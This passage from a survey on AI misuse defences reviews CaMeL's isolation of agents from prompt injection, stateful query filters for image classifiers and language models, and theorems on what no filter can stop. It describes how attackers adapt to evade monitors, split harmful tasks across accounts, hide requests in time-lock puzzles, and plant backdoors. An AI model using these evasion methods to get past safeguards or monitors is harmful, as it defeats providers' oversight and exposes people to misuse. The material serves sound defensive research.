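Anna's supposed address comes from the email, so it counts as untrusted. A policy might require approval for messages to any address the user doesn't already trust. The system would then ask the user before sending anything to the attacker's address, however convincing the email was.

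CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions. The program fixes which tools the agent can use, in what order and under what conditions. The model that writes the program never sees the attacker's text, so an injection cannot add a step. Better wording doesn't help the attacker, because CaMeL does not depend on recognising the attack. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

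A later comparison, in an appendix to *MetaPermit* (2026), which proposes another form of access control for agents, is consistent with this. The benchmark recorded 215 successful attacks on an undefended agent and 20 on CaMeL. Of the attacks on the undefended agent, 204 changed something in its environment. In all 20 CaMeL cases, the injected sentence appeared in the agent's reply, usually because the agent had repeated contaminated text word for word.

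### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally dangerous. One of their main criticisms is that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the agent tells the user, which *MetaPermit*'s 20 cases also illustrate. A user who reads an injected sentence in a summary may act on it.

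CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it does not help if someone tricks the user into pasting a malicious one. Information can also leak indirectly. If the program uses a secret number to decide how many times to repeat a harmless web request, anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests.

Someone must also write and maintain a policy for every tool. If the policies require approval too often, users may start to approve everything, a problem that CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the checks to the possible damage. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file would need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need full checks and strong proof of the user's identity. They also want filters on the user's request and the agent's answer, which would bring back the uncertainty of detection for the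 parts CaMeL does not cover.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model cannot write the program without reading the email. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper accepts this kind of loss of capability and recommends building agents that are deliberately unable to perform arbitrary tasks.

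Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are an especially hard case because the next click usually depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance with a branch for each foreseeable situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model then identified from the screen which situation had arisen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

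On 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the isolated version succeeded 28% of the time on a single attempt. The paper's headline figure of 57% counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, so achieving that rate in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt. The design used nearly twice as many tokens as an undefended agent.

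The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. An attacker still cannot add a step, but can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen and so steer the agent into a branch that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice sent the agent to the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a command like "click at this point" does not specify what the action will do, as "send this file to that address" does.

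Foerster and colleagues tried to catch the deception by comparing the screenshot with the page's code and by using a second model as a check. Attacks got past both filters. Narrow checks missed too many kinds of attack, and broader ones interfered with ordinary tasks.

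## Filters that watch a series of queries

The filters described so far check each input or conversation separately, so an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. A stateful filter keeps a record of earlier queries and checks them for signs of repeated attempts. An attacker who can't see inside an image classifier usually has to send it hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and compare the answers, which ordinary users seldom do.

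### Looking for near-duplicates

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a filter that stores each account's recent queries. An encoder turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar-looking images similar lists, so a slight rotation does not hide a match. For each new image, the filter finds the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone sent them all in random order.

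Two standard attacks still succeeded every time. The faster one needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries. That is the maximum rate for a test that needs 50 earlier images before it can respond. If each alarm closed an account, the attacker would use up about 288 accounts on a single adversarial example.

Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Blacklight*, compares each query with those from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

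1. It rounds every colour value to a coarse scale, which removes many tiny changes.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It adds a secret random value to each run and converts the result into a number with a one-way hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse.
4. It keeps the top 50 of these numbers, in numerical order, as the image's fingerprint.
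5. It rejects the image if more than 25 of the 50 match the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Suppose an attacker's new image differs from the last one in 30 values after rounding. Each value belongs to at most 20 runs, so at most 600 of the 3,053 runs change. The fingerprints should still share nearly 40 numbers, so Blacklight rejects the image. If the attacker alters 60% of the runs, at most about 20 numbers should match, and the image passes. A threshold of 15 would catch it, but in Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, that threshold raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless images a day would reject 7,400 of them.

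The false alarms would also fall mainly on certain users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from a security camera can look like an attack.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image datasets. It detected four of the attacks within seven queries on average and the fifth within 48. When it rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. They also tested it against attackers who knew about the filter and added noise to their queries or rotated them, but Blacklight detected every attack that found an adversarial example. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the filter's daily reset would have needed about three years.

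### Attacks adjusted to the filter

These adaptive tests were too weak. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) observed that an attacker can learn from each rejection how similar two queries can be without being rejected. Their attacks use this information to keep queries just far enough apart. Earlier attackers had altered their queries without it, and either failed to evade the filter or disrupted their own search for an adversarial input.

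They adjusted six standard attacks in this way. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the standard versions never succeeded, while the adjusted ones succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. On ImageNet, the range was 38% to 100%. An attacker needs only one method that works, and for Blacklight and two similar filters, at least one adjusted attack reached 99% on every dataset. With a stricter threshold for Blacklight, equivalent to 15 matches, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images. Attacks did not need this adjustment to beat the 2019 filter, because newer attacks use so few queries that two or three accounts can be enough when the attacker will accept any wrong label.

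The filters made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,500 queries instead of about 900. Online services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the attack cost less than a dollar more. The largest increase in cost was about $18.

Researchers who design new attacks now test them against Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight caught rival attacks 95% to 100% of the time but never caught a randomised version of the paper's own attack.

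### What a flagged query costs

Prices per query leave out the attacker's largest expense if the provider also punishes users. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost of an attack as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the classifier labels as forbidden content. An ordinary upload costs almost nothing, but a few forbidden ones can cost the attacker an account. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. At least half the queries in the standard attacks they measured were flagged.

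Researchers redesigned one attack to make fewer flagged queries, even if it needed more queries overall, and tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If each account can be flagged seven times, the original attack needs 25 accounts and the new one 12. The redesign adds 86 queries and avoids 93 flags, so it helps the attacker even if avoiding a flag matters only about as much as saving a query.

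Attackers sometimes gain less by replacing flagged queries with unflagged ones. When Debenedetti and colleagues limited the total distance between the original and altered images, their stealthiest attack cut flagged queries by less than half and increased the total number of queries at least 350-fold. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that unflagged queries are expensive too, since such attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones.

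The strength of a ban therefore depends on the price of a new account. Suppose, with invented prices, that an attack uses up 25 accounts. If an account costs 20 cents, the bans cost the attacker $5. If every account requires a checked identity that costs $100 to fake or borrow, they cost $2,500. Bans and limits on how fast each account may send queries hardly hinder an attacker who already controls thousands of accounts. This is one reason Li and colleagues chose to reject queries instead of closing accounts. Another is that a harmless user who triggers a false alarm then loses one answer instead of the whole account.

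### Grouping queries to language models

Near-duplicates are harder to recognise in text, because an attacker can reword a request completely. Many harmless users also ask similar questions, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore use a language model to judge groups of requests. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request looks. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the request to the group with the most similar list. If one request looks suspicious enough, or a group collects several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together, whichever accounts they came from.

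Brown and colleagues built the system to catch cyberattacks split across many accounts. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false refusals, so the history does help. But a 1.47% rate means 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations. The advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

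Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reuse variants of it even after they change accounts.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this design against automated searches for jailbreaks. The filter sends a group of queries to the second model once the group has five members, and blocks all later queries that fall into a group judged harmful. One search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses only whether the filter blocked each query. It got past a filter without memory for 77% of harmful requests and never got past the stateful one. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites failed requests, fell from 80% to 9%.

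Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both searches and got much the same results as on images. When the attacker kept queries far enough apart in meaning that no group grew large enough for review, the searches succeeded 97% and 100% of the time. When the attacker misled the second model about what it was reading, both succeeded every time. A third attack targeted other users by getting the filter to block groups of ordinary questions. With 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, it raised the share of harmless queries blocked by 5.2 percentage points. Even without an attack, the filter blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the filter without memory.

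The filter in these tests was weaker than one a large provider could build. It used general-purpose models with written instructions instead of classifiers trained for the task, and it had no account information. The searches could use up to 9,600 or 250,000 queries for each harmful request, and a provider might notice that volume if it came from a few customers.

### Reviewing and banning accounts

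A provider can also look for misuse after conversations have ended. This allows slower and more thorough analysis, but by then the user already has the answers. Sabolić and colleagues summarise two methods that Anthropic has published for such reviews. Clio sorts millions of conversations into a hierarchy of groups so that analysts can find patterns of use. Hierarchical summarisation examines individual users in more depth for signs of harm.

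One case from 2025 indicates that reviews of multiple sessions can find attackers whom single-query filters miss. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty victims and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Brown and colleagues recount that Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. By then the agent had done some of the work, and one case is not enough to estimate how many similar operations went unnoticed.

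A history of each user's exchanges also makes bans fairer. If a filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's did, and every flag is a random false alarm, a user with 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.002% chance of three or more. But real false alarms aren't random. A virologist may set off the same classifier every day, so a provider that counts flags without reading the conversations will ban some of the people whose work is closest to the forbidden subjects. Meta's graduated penalties reduce the damage from mistakes, since an account is restricted for one day at seven violations and thirty days at ten.

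Bans deter a determined attacker only if the provider can recognise the same person behind a new account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful task into harmless questions and send them from accounts that the provider cannot connect. They conclude that if these attackers can retry after a block, analysing the requests is not enough, and the defence also needs something like reliable links between identities or a cost for each new one. They add that strong identity checks make a service less private and less accessible.

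### Storage and privacy

Storage is cheap for image filters. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of up to 32 bytes each, so a million fingerprints fit in 2 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who queried Google's image service at the maximum allowed rate for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which would cost 14 cents a month to store. Neither filter has to keep the images themselves, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid partly because storing queries for longer than necessary puts users' privacy at risk. Blacklight's one-way hashes reveal even less about the images than the numbers produced by Chen and colleagues' encoder.

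Filters for language models intrude further on privacy. The second model has to read what people wrote, so the provider must keep the text of at least some conversations and compare it across unrelated customers. A short retention period limits the intrusion but lets a patient attacker wait until earlier queries are deleted. A longer period increases the number of stored queries that a harmless one might resemble.

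### Attacks developed on another model

Storing more query history does not help against an attacker who perfects an adversarial example on a substitute classifier, because the attacker may then need to send the real service only one query.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their filter cannot detect this, and proposed combining it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made for several other networks. In their test, the most successful transferred attack caused errors on 73.8% of images with an ordinary classifier and 14.4% with the specially trained one. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The test used standard attacks built on one substitute network, so it does not show how well the classifier would resist an attacker who had prepared for that training.

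The same method works on filters for language models. To mislead the second model, Sabolić and colleagues prepared a fixed piece of text on a substitute model and added it unchanged to every query. They still had to search for a way past the first filter, which judges queries one at a time. If anyone can download that filter, as with PromptGuard, an attacker could run this search in private too. The provider would then receive only the finished attack, and could stop it only with a filter that recognises it from one query.

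## What no filter can stop

Most of the failures described so far were specific to particular filters, and a better design might have avoided them. Some researchers argue that certain attacks will get past any filter. Their proofs are valid under their assumptions, but those assumptions only partly match real systems.

### Judging what a text would do

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern a text's form, from semantic rules, which concern what it means or does. A program can always check a syntactic rule, such as a list of banned words. Guard classifiers mostly enforce semantic rules, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that no program can do this reliably for everything a language model might write.

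Language models often write computer programs, and no filter can always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. Suppose one could. Take any program $e$, and build a new one that first runs $e$ without access to the files and then, if $e$ finishes, deletes them. The new program deletes the files exactly when $e$ finishes, so the filter could be used to tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

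A perfect filter would block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, assuming the model can produce every finite text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

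Real models have a length limit, and only finitely many texts fit within it. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each text, but the table would be impossibly large. Glukhov and colleagues concede that, because of the length limit, the undecidability result does not strictly apply to real systems, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

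An infinite number of errors also says little about how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the traffic as one likes. It simply passes a long list of acceptable texts that covers nearly everything the model writes. Attackers, however, do not follow the usual pattern of use. If they account for a share $\alpha$ of uses, succeed with probability $\sigma$ and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

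$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda .$$

To take invented figures, if one use in 100,000 is hostile, half of the hostile uses succeed, and each success causes a loss of $1 million, the average loss is $5 per use. This is true however few mistakes the filter makes on ordinary traffic.

Undecidability does not prevent a monitor from enforcing a rule if the monitor can observe and stop each action. For example, it can enforce a ban on deleting files by blocking every delete command. CaMeL's interpreter has the same advantage when it checks each tool call. A monitor loses this advantage when the action is delivering a text and whether to block it depends on what the text means.

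Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does apply to texts of limited length. If the user and the model share a code that the filter lacks, any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that had to block every possible disguise would have to block everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter checks only the answer. A filter that also checks the request, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may find the code explained there. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover such filters.

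### Splitting a task into harmless questions

A user may also get past a filter without a code, by asking for harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and putting the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

Suppose a homework assistant must not answer a test question that asks how many square tiles, 30 centimetres wide, cover a floor of 3.6 by 2.4 metres. In one conversation, a pupil asks how many times 30 centimetres goes into 3.6 metres and gets 12. In another, the pupil asks the same about 2.4 metres, gets 8, and multiplies the two numbers to get the answer, 96. Neither question mentions tiles or the test, and a filter that blocked them would have to refuse ordinary division.

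To get a forbidden answer by asking for its harmless parts, a person has to know how the problem splits up and how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues name this as the main practical limit on such attacks. For example, a model that will supply any letter of the alphabet does not reveal a secret text, because the user would have to know which letters to ask for and in what order.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure what such an attacker gains. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of $p_0$ before the conversations and $p_1$ after them, the leakage is

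$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Without the first factor, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the attacker learns almost nothing from the smaller rise.

The pupil starts with four equally likely answers, so $p_0$ is 0.25. If the pupil learns only that the answer is a multiple of 12, 84 and 96 remain. The probability rises to 0.5, and the leakage is 0.35 using natural logarithms. If the pupil learns only that the answer is a multiple of 8, 88 and 96 remain, and the leakage is also 0.35. Both facts together make the pupil certain, and the leakage is 1.39, twice the sum of the separate figures. A filter that checks each response separately will underestimate what the responses reveal together.

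Glukhov and colleagues tested the attack on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Meta's guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model broke each question into parts, put them to a larger model guarded by that classifier, and combined the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, the average leakage on biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak that rewrites failed requests. The splitting attack typically took six exchanges and raised 0.34 flags on average, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, but one difference could easily be due to chance.

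These results show that facts leak past a filter, but not that a beginner could complete a dangerous project, which takes more than answering multiple-choice questions. The baseline was also what the attacking model could answer on its own, and a search engine might have supplied some of the same facts.

The method extends to agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful tasks into three to nine steps each. It runs each step through three guard models, without the rest of the task, to check that the step looks harmless. An attacker can also spread the steps over several models, as Trajectory Labs did in its tests of Claude Fable 5.1. A provider that keeps a full history of its own traffic would still miss the steps done elsewhere.

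A monitor that follows a whole series of requests has some chance of noticing a harmful task split across them. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), nobody can give the monitor a complete list of harmful aims in advance. But an agent working through a split task typically does something suspicious, such as collecting login details, several steps before the end, and the monitor may catch that.

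A provider could instead limit the leakage directly by withholding answers at random, a defence described by Glukhov and colleagues. If the most revealing answer would leak an amount $L$ and the provider tolerates $\varepsilon$, the model answers with probability $\varepsilon/L$. For $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it answers one question in twenty, so honest users with the same questions lose 95% of the value. The provider also has to set a stricter limit if it expects attackers to ask many questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with a guarantee of this kind makes the model less useful, especially where honest users want to know the same things as attackers.

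### A puzzle that the filter has no time to solve

The 2024 proposal for AI firewalls left open whether a small model can guard a more capable one. Zhu and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who recommended that a filter match the abilities of the model it protects. Most developers use a much smaller filter because a large one adds cost and delay.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this gap can be fatal. Their theorem starts from any source $G$ of innocent prompts, provided that the prompts are varied enough. It states that there is a language model $M'$ and a source of hostile prompts $G'$, about as fast as $G$, such that:

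- the prompts from $G'$ make $M'$ give harmful answers, and
- no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can tell them from the prompts that $G$ produces.

The filter may query $M'$ during training but has no access to its weights. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one can make quickly but solve only by a long series of steps, and Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known kind in 1996. The puzzle maker multiplies two large primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and publishes $n$ and $r$. The solution is

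$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. Cryptographers believe that nobody can take a substantial shortcut without knowing the primes, even with many computers working in parallel. The maker knows them and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

In a toy version, $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and ends at 16. The maker divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$. With large primes, $t$ can be in the billions while the maker's calculation stays short.

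In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. $M'$ has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter has to decide sooner. A prompt full of strange numbers would look suspicious, so the attacker also disguises the puzzle. Text generators use random numbers to choose between words. $G'$ uses the puzzle instead, and because the puzzle looks random, the resulting prompt reads like any other from $G$. $M'$ can work back from the words to the puzzle. On innocent prompts, $M'$ almost always behaves like an ordinary model, so routine tests would probably not expose it.

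### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a model like $M'$ exists, not that every language model is like it. $M'$ finds and solves hidden puzzles because it was constructed that way for the proof. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside auditor who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer for a regulator, but a developer only needs a filter that works for its own model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as true of every filter-based system, which is more than the theorem establishes.

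"Significantly faster" is also a strict condition. In the formal version, $M'$ needs roughly $t$ steps, and the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\epsilon}$, for some unspecified $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were one half, a model that took a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to well under a million. The theorem does not cover a filter that always gets a tenth of the model's computing time, and a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had such a capable and trustworthy filter could use it instead of the model. The proof does not settle whether such a filter is worth having.

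The theorem also does not rule out filters that read answers, because $M'$ replies to the hidden request in plain language. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters more powerful than the model. Its weakness is its definition of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof constructs the measure of harm together with the model. An answer counts as harmful if it conceals a puzzle with harmful content, and detecting this may take far longer than any filter can run.

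Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. The theorem has little bearing on plainly worded instructions for making a weapon.

The prompt theorem also does not apply to filters that read the model's internal state. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, conclude that a filter needs both access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model. Access to the internals may reduce the need for computing power. $M'$ has to unlock the harmful request before it can answer, so from then on the request is somewhere in its internal state. A probe that uses little computing power might find the request there without having to unlock it,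 although it is not guaranteed to recognise it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes a related case for using internal signals that outside guards cannot reach.

Ordinary attackers seldom need cryptography. The filters in earlier sections fell to rephrasing and repeated trials, which the theorem does not cover. However, Quanta Magazine reports that an attack inspired by this work got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots in October 2025, and that its lead author said it used no cryptography. The gap in ability is therefore a practical weakness, but no proof shows that such a simple disguise must escape every filter, and developers can train a filter to recognise it. Ball and colleagues add that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million on the cryptocurrency system Ethereum through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical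 curiosity.

The theorem is most useful for checking claims, as is Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them. If a developer promises that a small filter will catch every hostile prompt for any model, the promise can hold only if a well-tested cryptographic assumption is false.

### Threats outside the filter's path

A filter protects only the copy of the model that it surrounds. Anyone who downloads open weights, or steals closed ones, can run the model without the filter or any probes. Refusals trained into the model stay in the weights, but further training can remove them. Zhu and colleagues note that open models allow unregulated use and modification, but also help outsiders do safety research. A fix may not reach the copies, because their users have to install it.

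Other attackers act before the filter is in place. Developers train models on vast amounts of text written by strangers, some of whom may have written it to plant a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues point out that attackers get another opportunity each time developers update a model with new data. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company hired to build a system could itself insert a backdoor and sell the key to the highest bidder.

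The trigger does pass through the filter, but it may look entirely ordinary. Ball and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for this case. If the model contains a secret key shared with the attacker, no polynomial-time filter can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, even if the filter has far more computing power than the model. This covers essentially every filter anyone could run in practice. The proof needs only standard encryption, not time-lock puzzles. The theorem applies most directly to a dishonest builder, since someone who can only slip text into the training data would probably struggle to install a working decryption procedure. The defence has to begin with control over who trains the model and on what data, since repairs such as Patcher start only after a reported failure.

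Finally, some harm depends on what people do with a permitted answer. A bank and a fraudster could send the same email asking customers to check their account details. The filter receives the request and the draft, neither of which shows who will send the email or to whom. A provider can learn more by checking who its users are, as Anthropic does before giving organisations access to Mythos 5.2.

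Refusing every such request would also do harm. Amer and colleagues argue that blocked answers may include the warnings people need to recognise a danger. A trainer who teaches staff to spot fraudulent emails needs convincing examples.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence can be useful even when it provably cannot stop every attack. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can recognise every computer virus, yet companies still run antivirus software. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures, such as access controls and user monitoring, for a problem they consider unsolvable in general. This fits the view of Zhu and colleagues that making attacks harder can be enough.

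A filter that attackers can bypass is still useful if getting a harmful result takes them more time and money than the result is worth. To show this, testers would have to measure how much time and money people with realistic skills need to complete a whole harmful task, with and without the filter. The share of prompts blocked is a poor substitute, because attackers can retry.

How much a filter raises the cost of misuse also depends on the attacker's cheapest alternative. Suppose, with invented prices, that a filter raises the cost of misusing a hosted model from $10 to $100,000, but an unfiltered open model does the same job for $1,000. The attacker can switch to the open model, so the cost of misuse rises only to $1,000, and improving the filter will not raise it further. The filter is worth much more when the hosted model can provide help that no freely available model or textbook can.

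An attack may cost far more to find than to use. Red teamers took 100 hours to find the one universal jailbreak they reported against Anthropic's exchange classifier. At $50 an hour, that is $5,000. If the finder shares it with a thousand people, the cost is $5 per person, and they can all use it until the developer blocks it. Evidence about cost should therefore include how easily an attack spreads and how long it keeps working.

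The evidence so far is mixed. Storing earlier queries barely made image classifiers harder to attack, whereas Anthropic's newer classifiers seem to have made universal jailbreaks slower to find. However, the red teamers' hours measure how long they searched for answers to a set of test questions, not how long it would take to complete a weapon or a cyberattack.

Amer and colleagues recommend that whoever writes a rule for a model's output should state which errors are tolerable, at what rate, under what pattern of use and against which attacker. Testers could check whether a model meets such a rule, but they could never confirm that it will not produce anything dangerous.

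## Filters and repairs combined in one system

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through, so developers seldom rely on one alone. They put one filter before the model and another after it, train the model to resist attacks, and retrain the filters when an attacker succeeds. MagNet, an early combination, paired detectors with a module that rebuilds images, but an attack aimed at both parts together defeated it. Combining defences helps more when they fail on different inputs.

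### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either of them flags. If their errors are independent, a tenth of the attacks that get past one filter also get past the other, so the pair misses 1%. A third filter like them would reduce this to 0.1%. Adding filters can also cause more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, two of them flag up to 2% and three up to 3%.

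Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for filters whose errors are not independent. If two filters judge the same inputs and miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks, together they miss

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $\rho=0$ this is the simple product. With two 10% filters and a correlation of 0.4, it is $0.01+0.4\times0.09$, or 4.6%. With a correlation of 1 it is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing.

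Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how correlated filters' errors are on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a filter should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text missed 13.4% by itself. Combining the rules with one of the judges reduced the misses to 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent.

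Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where $P$ is the share that all the layers miss together and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge to about 2.1. Part of the judges' overlap arises because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang could not pin down how large that part is, and the estimates run from 32% to 62%.

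Nobody revised these actions to get past the filters, so the near-independence of rules and judges may not hold under attack. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection they did not target, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

A miss rate is an average over a collection of attacks, but an attacker does not choose from that collection at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each of two filters misses 100 of them, including 10 that both miss. The pair's miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those 10 can use it every time. Independent errors make these shared gaps rarer and harder to find, but attackers can still search for them directly.

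### Ensembles of weak detectors

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on image classifiers. They combined three detectors that different groups had designed separately: two trained networks, by Gong's and Metzen's groups, and Feinman's density score. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. For the attacker, this amounts to a single detector with the score

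$$D(x)=\max_j D_j(x),$$

because an image that keeps the highest score below the threshold gets past all three. The usual attack on a classifier and its detector then works without further changes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between original and altered images rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18 with all three detectors. That is an increase of about 60%, but a person still cannot see the difference.

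To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues made images that fooled one detector and tried them on the others. Images made to fool Gong's network also fooled the density score 96% of the time, and those made for Metzen's fooled it 92% of the time. Adding the density score to either network would therefore have stopped fewer than one in ten of these images, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. But images made to fool the density score fooled the two networks only about 20% of the time, so a combination can look strong against an attacker who has prepared for only one part of it.

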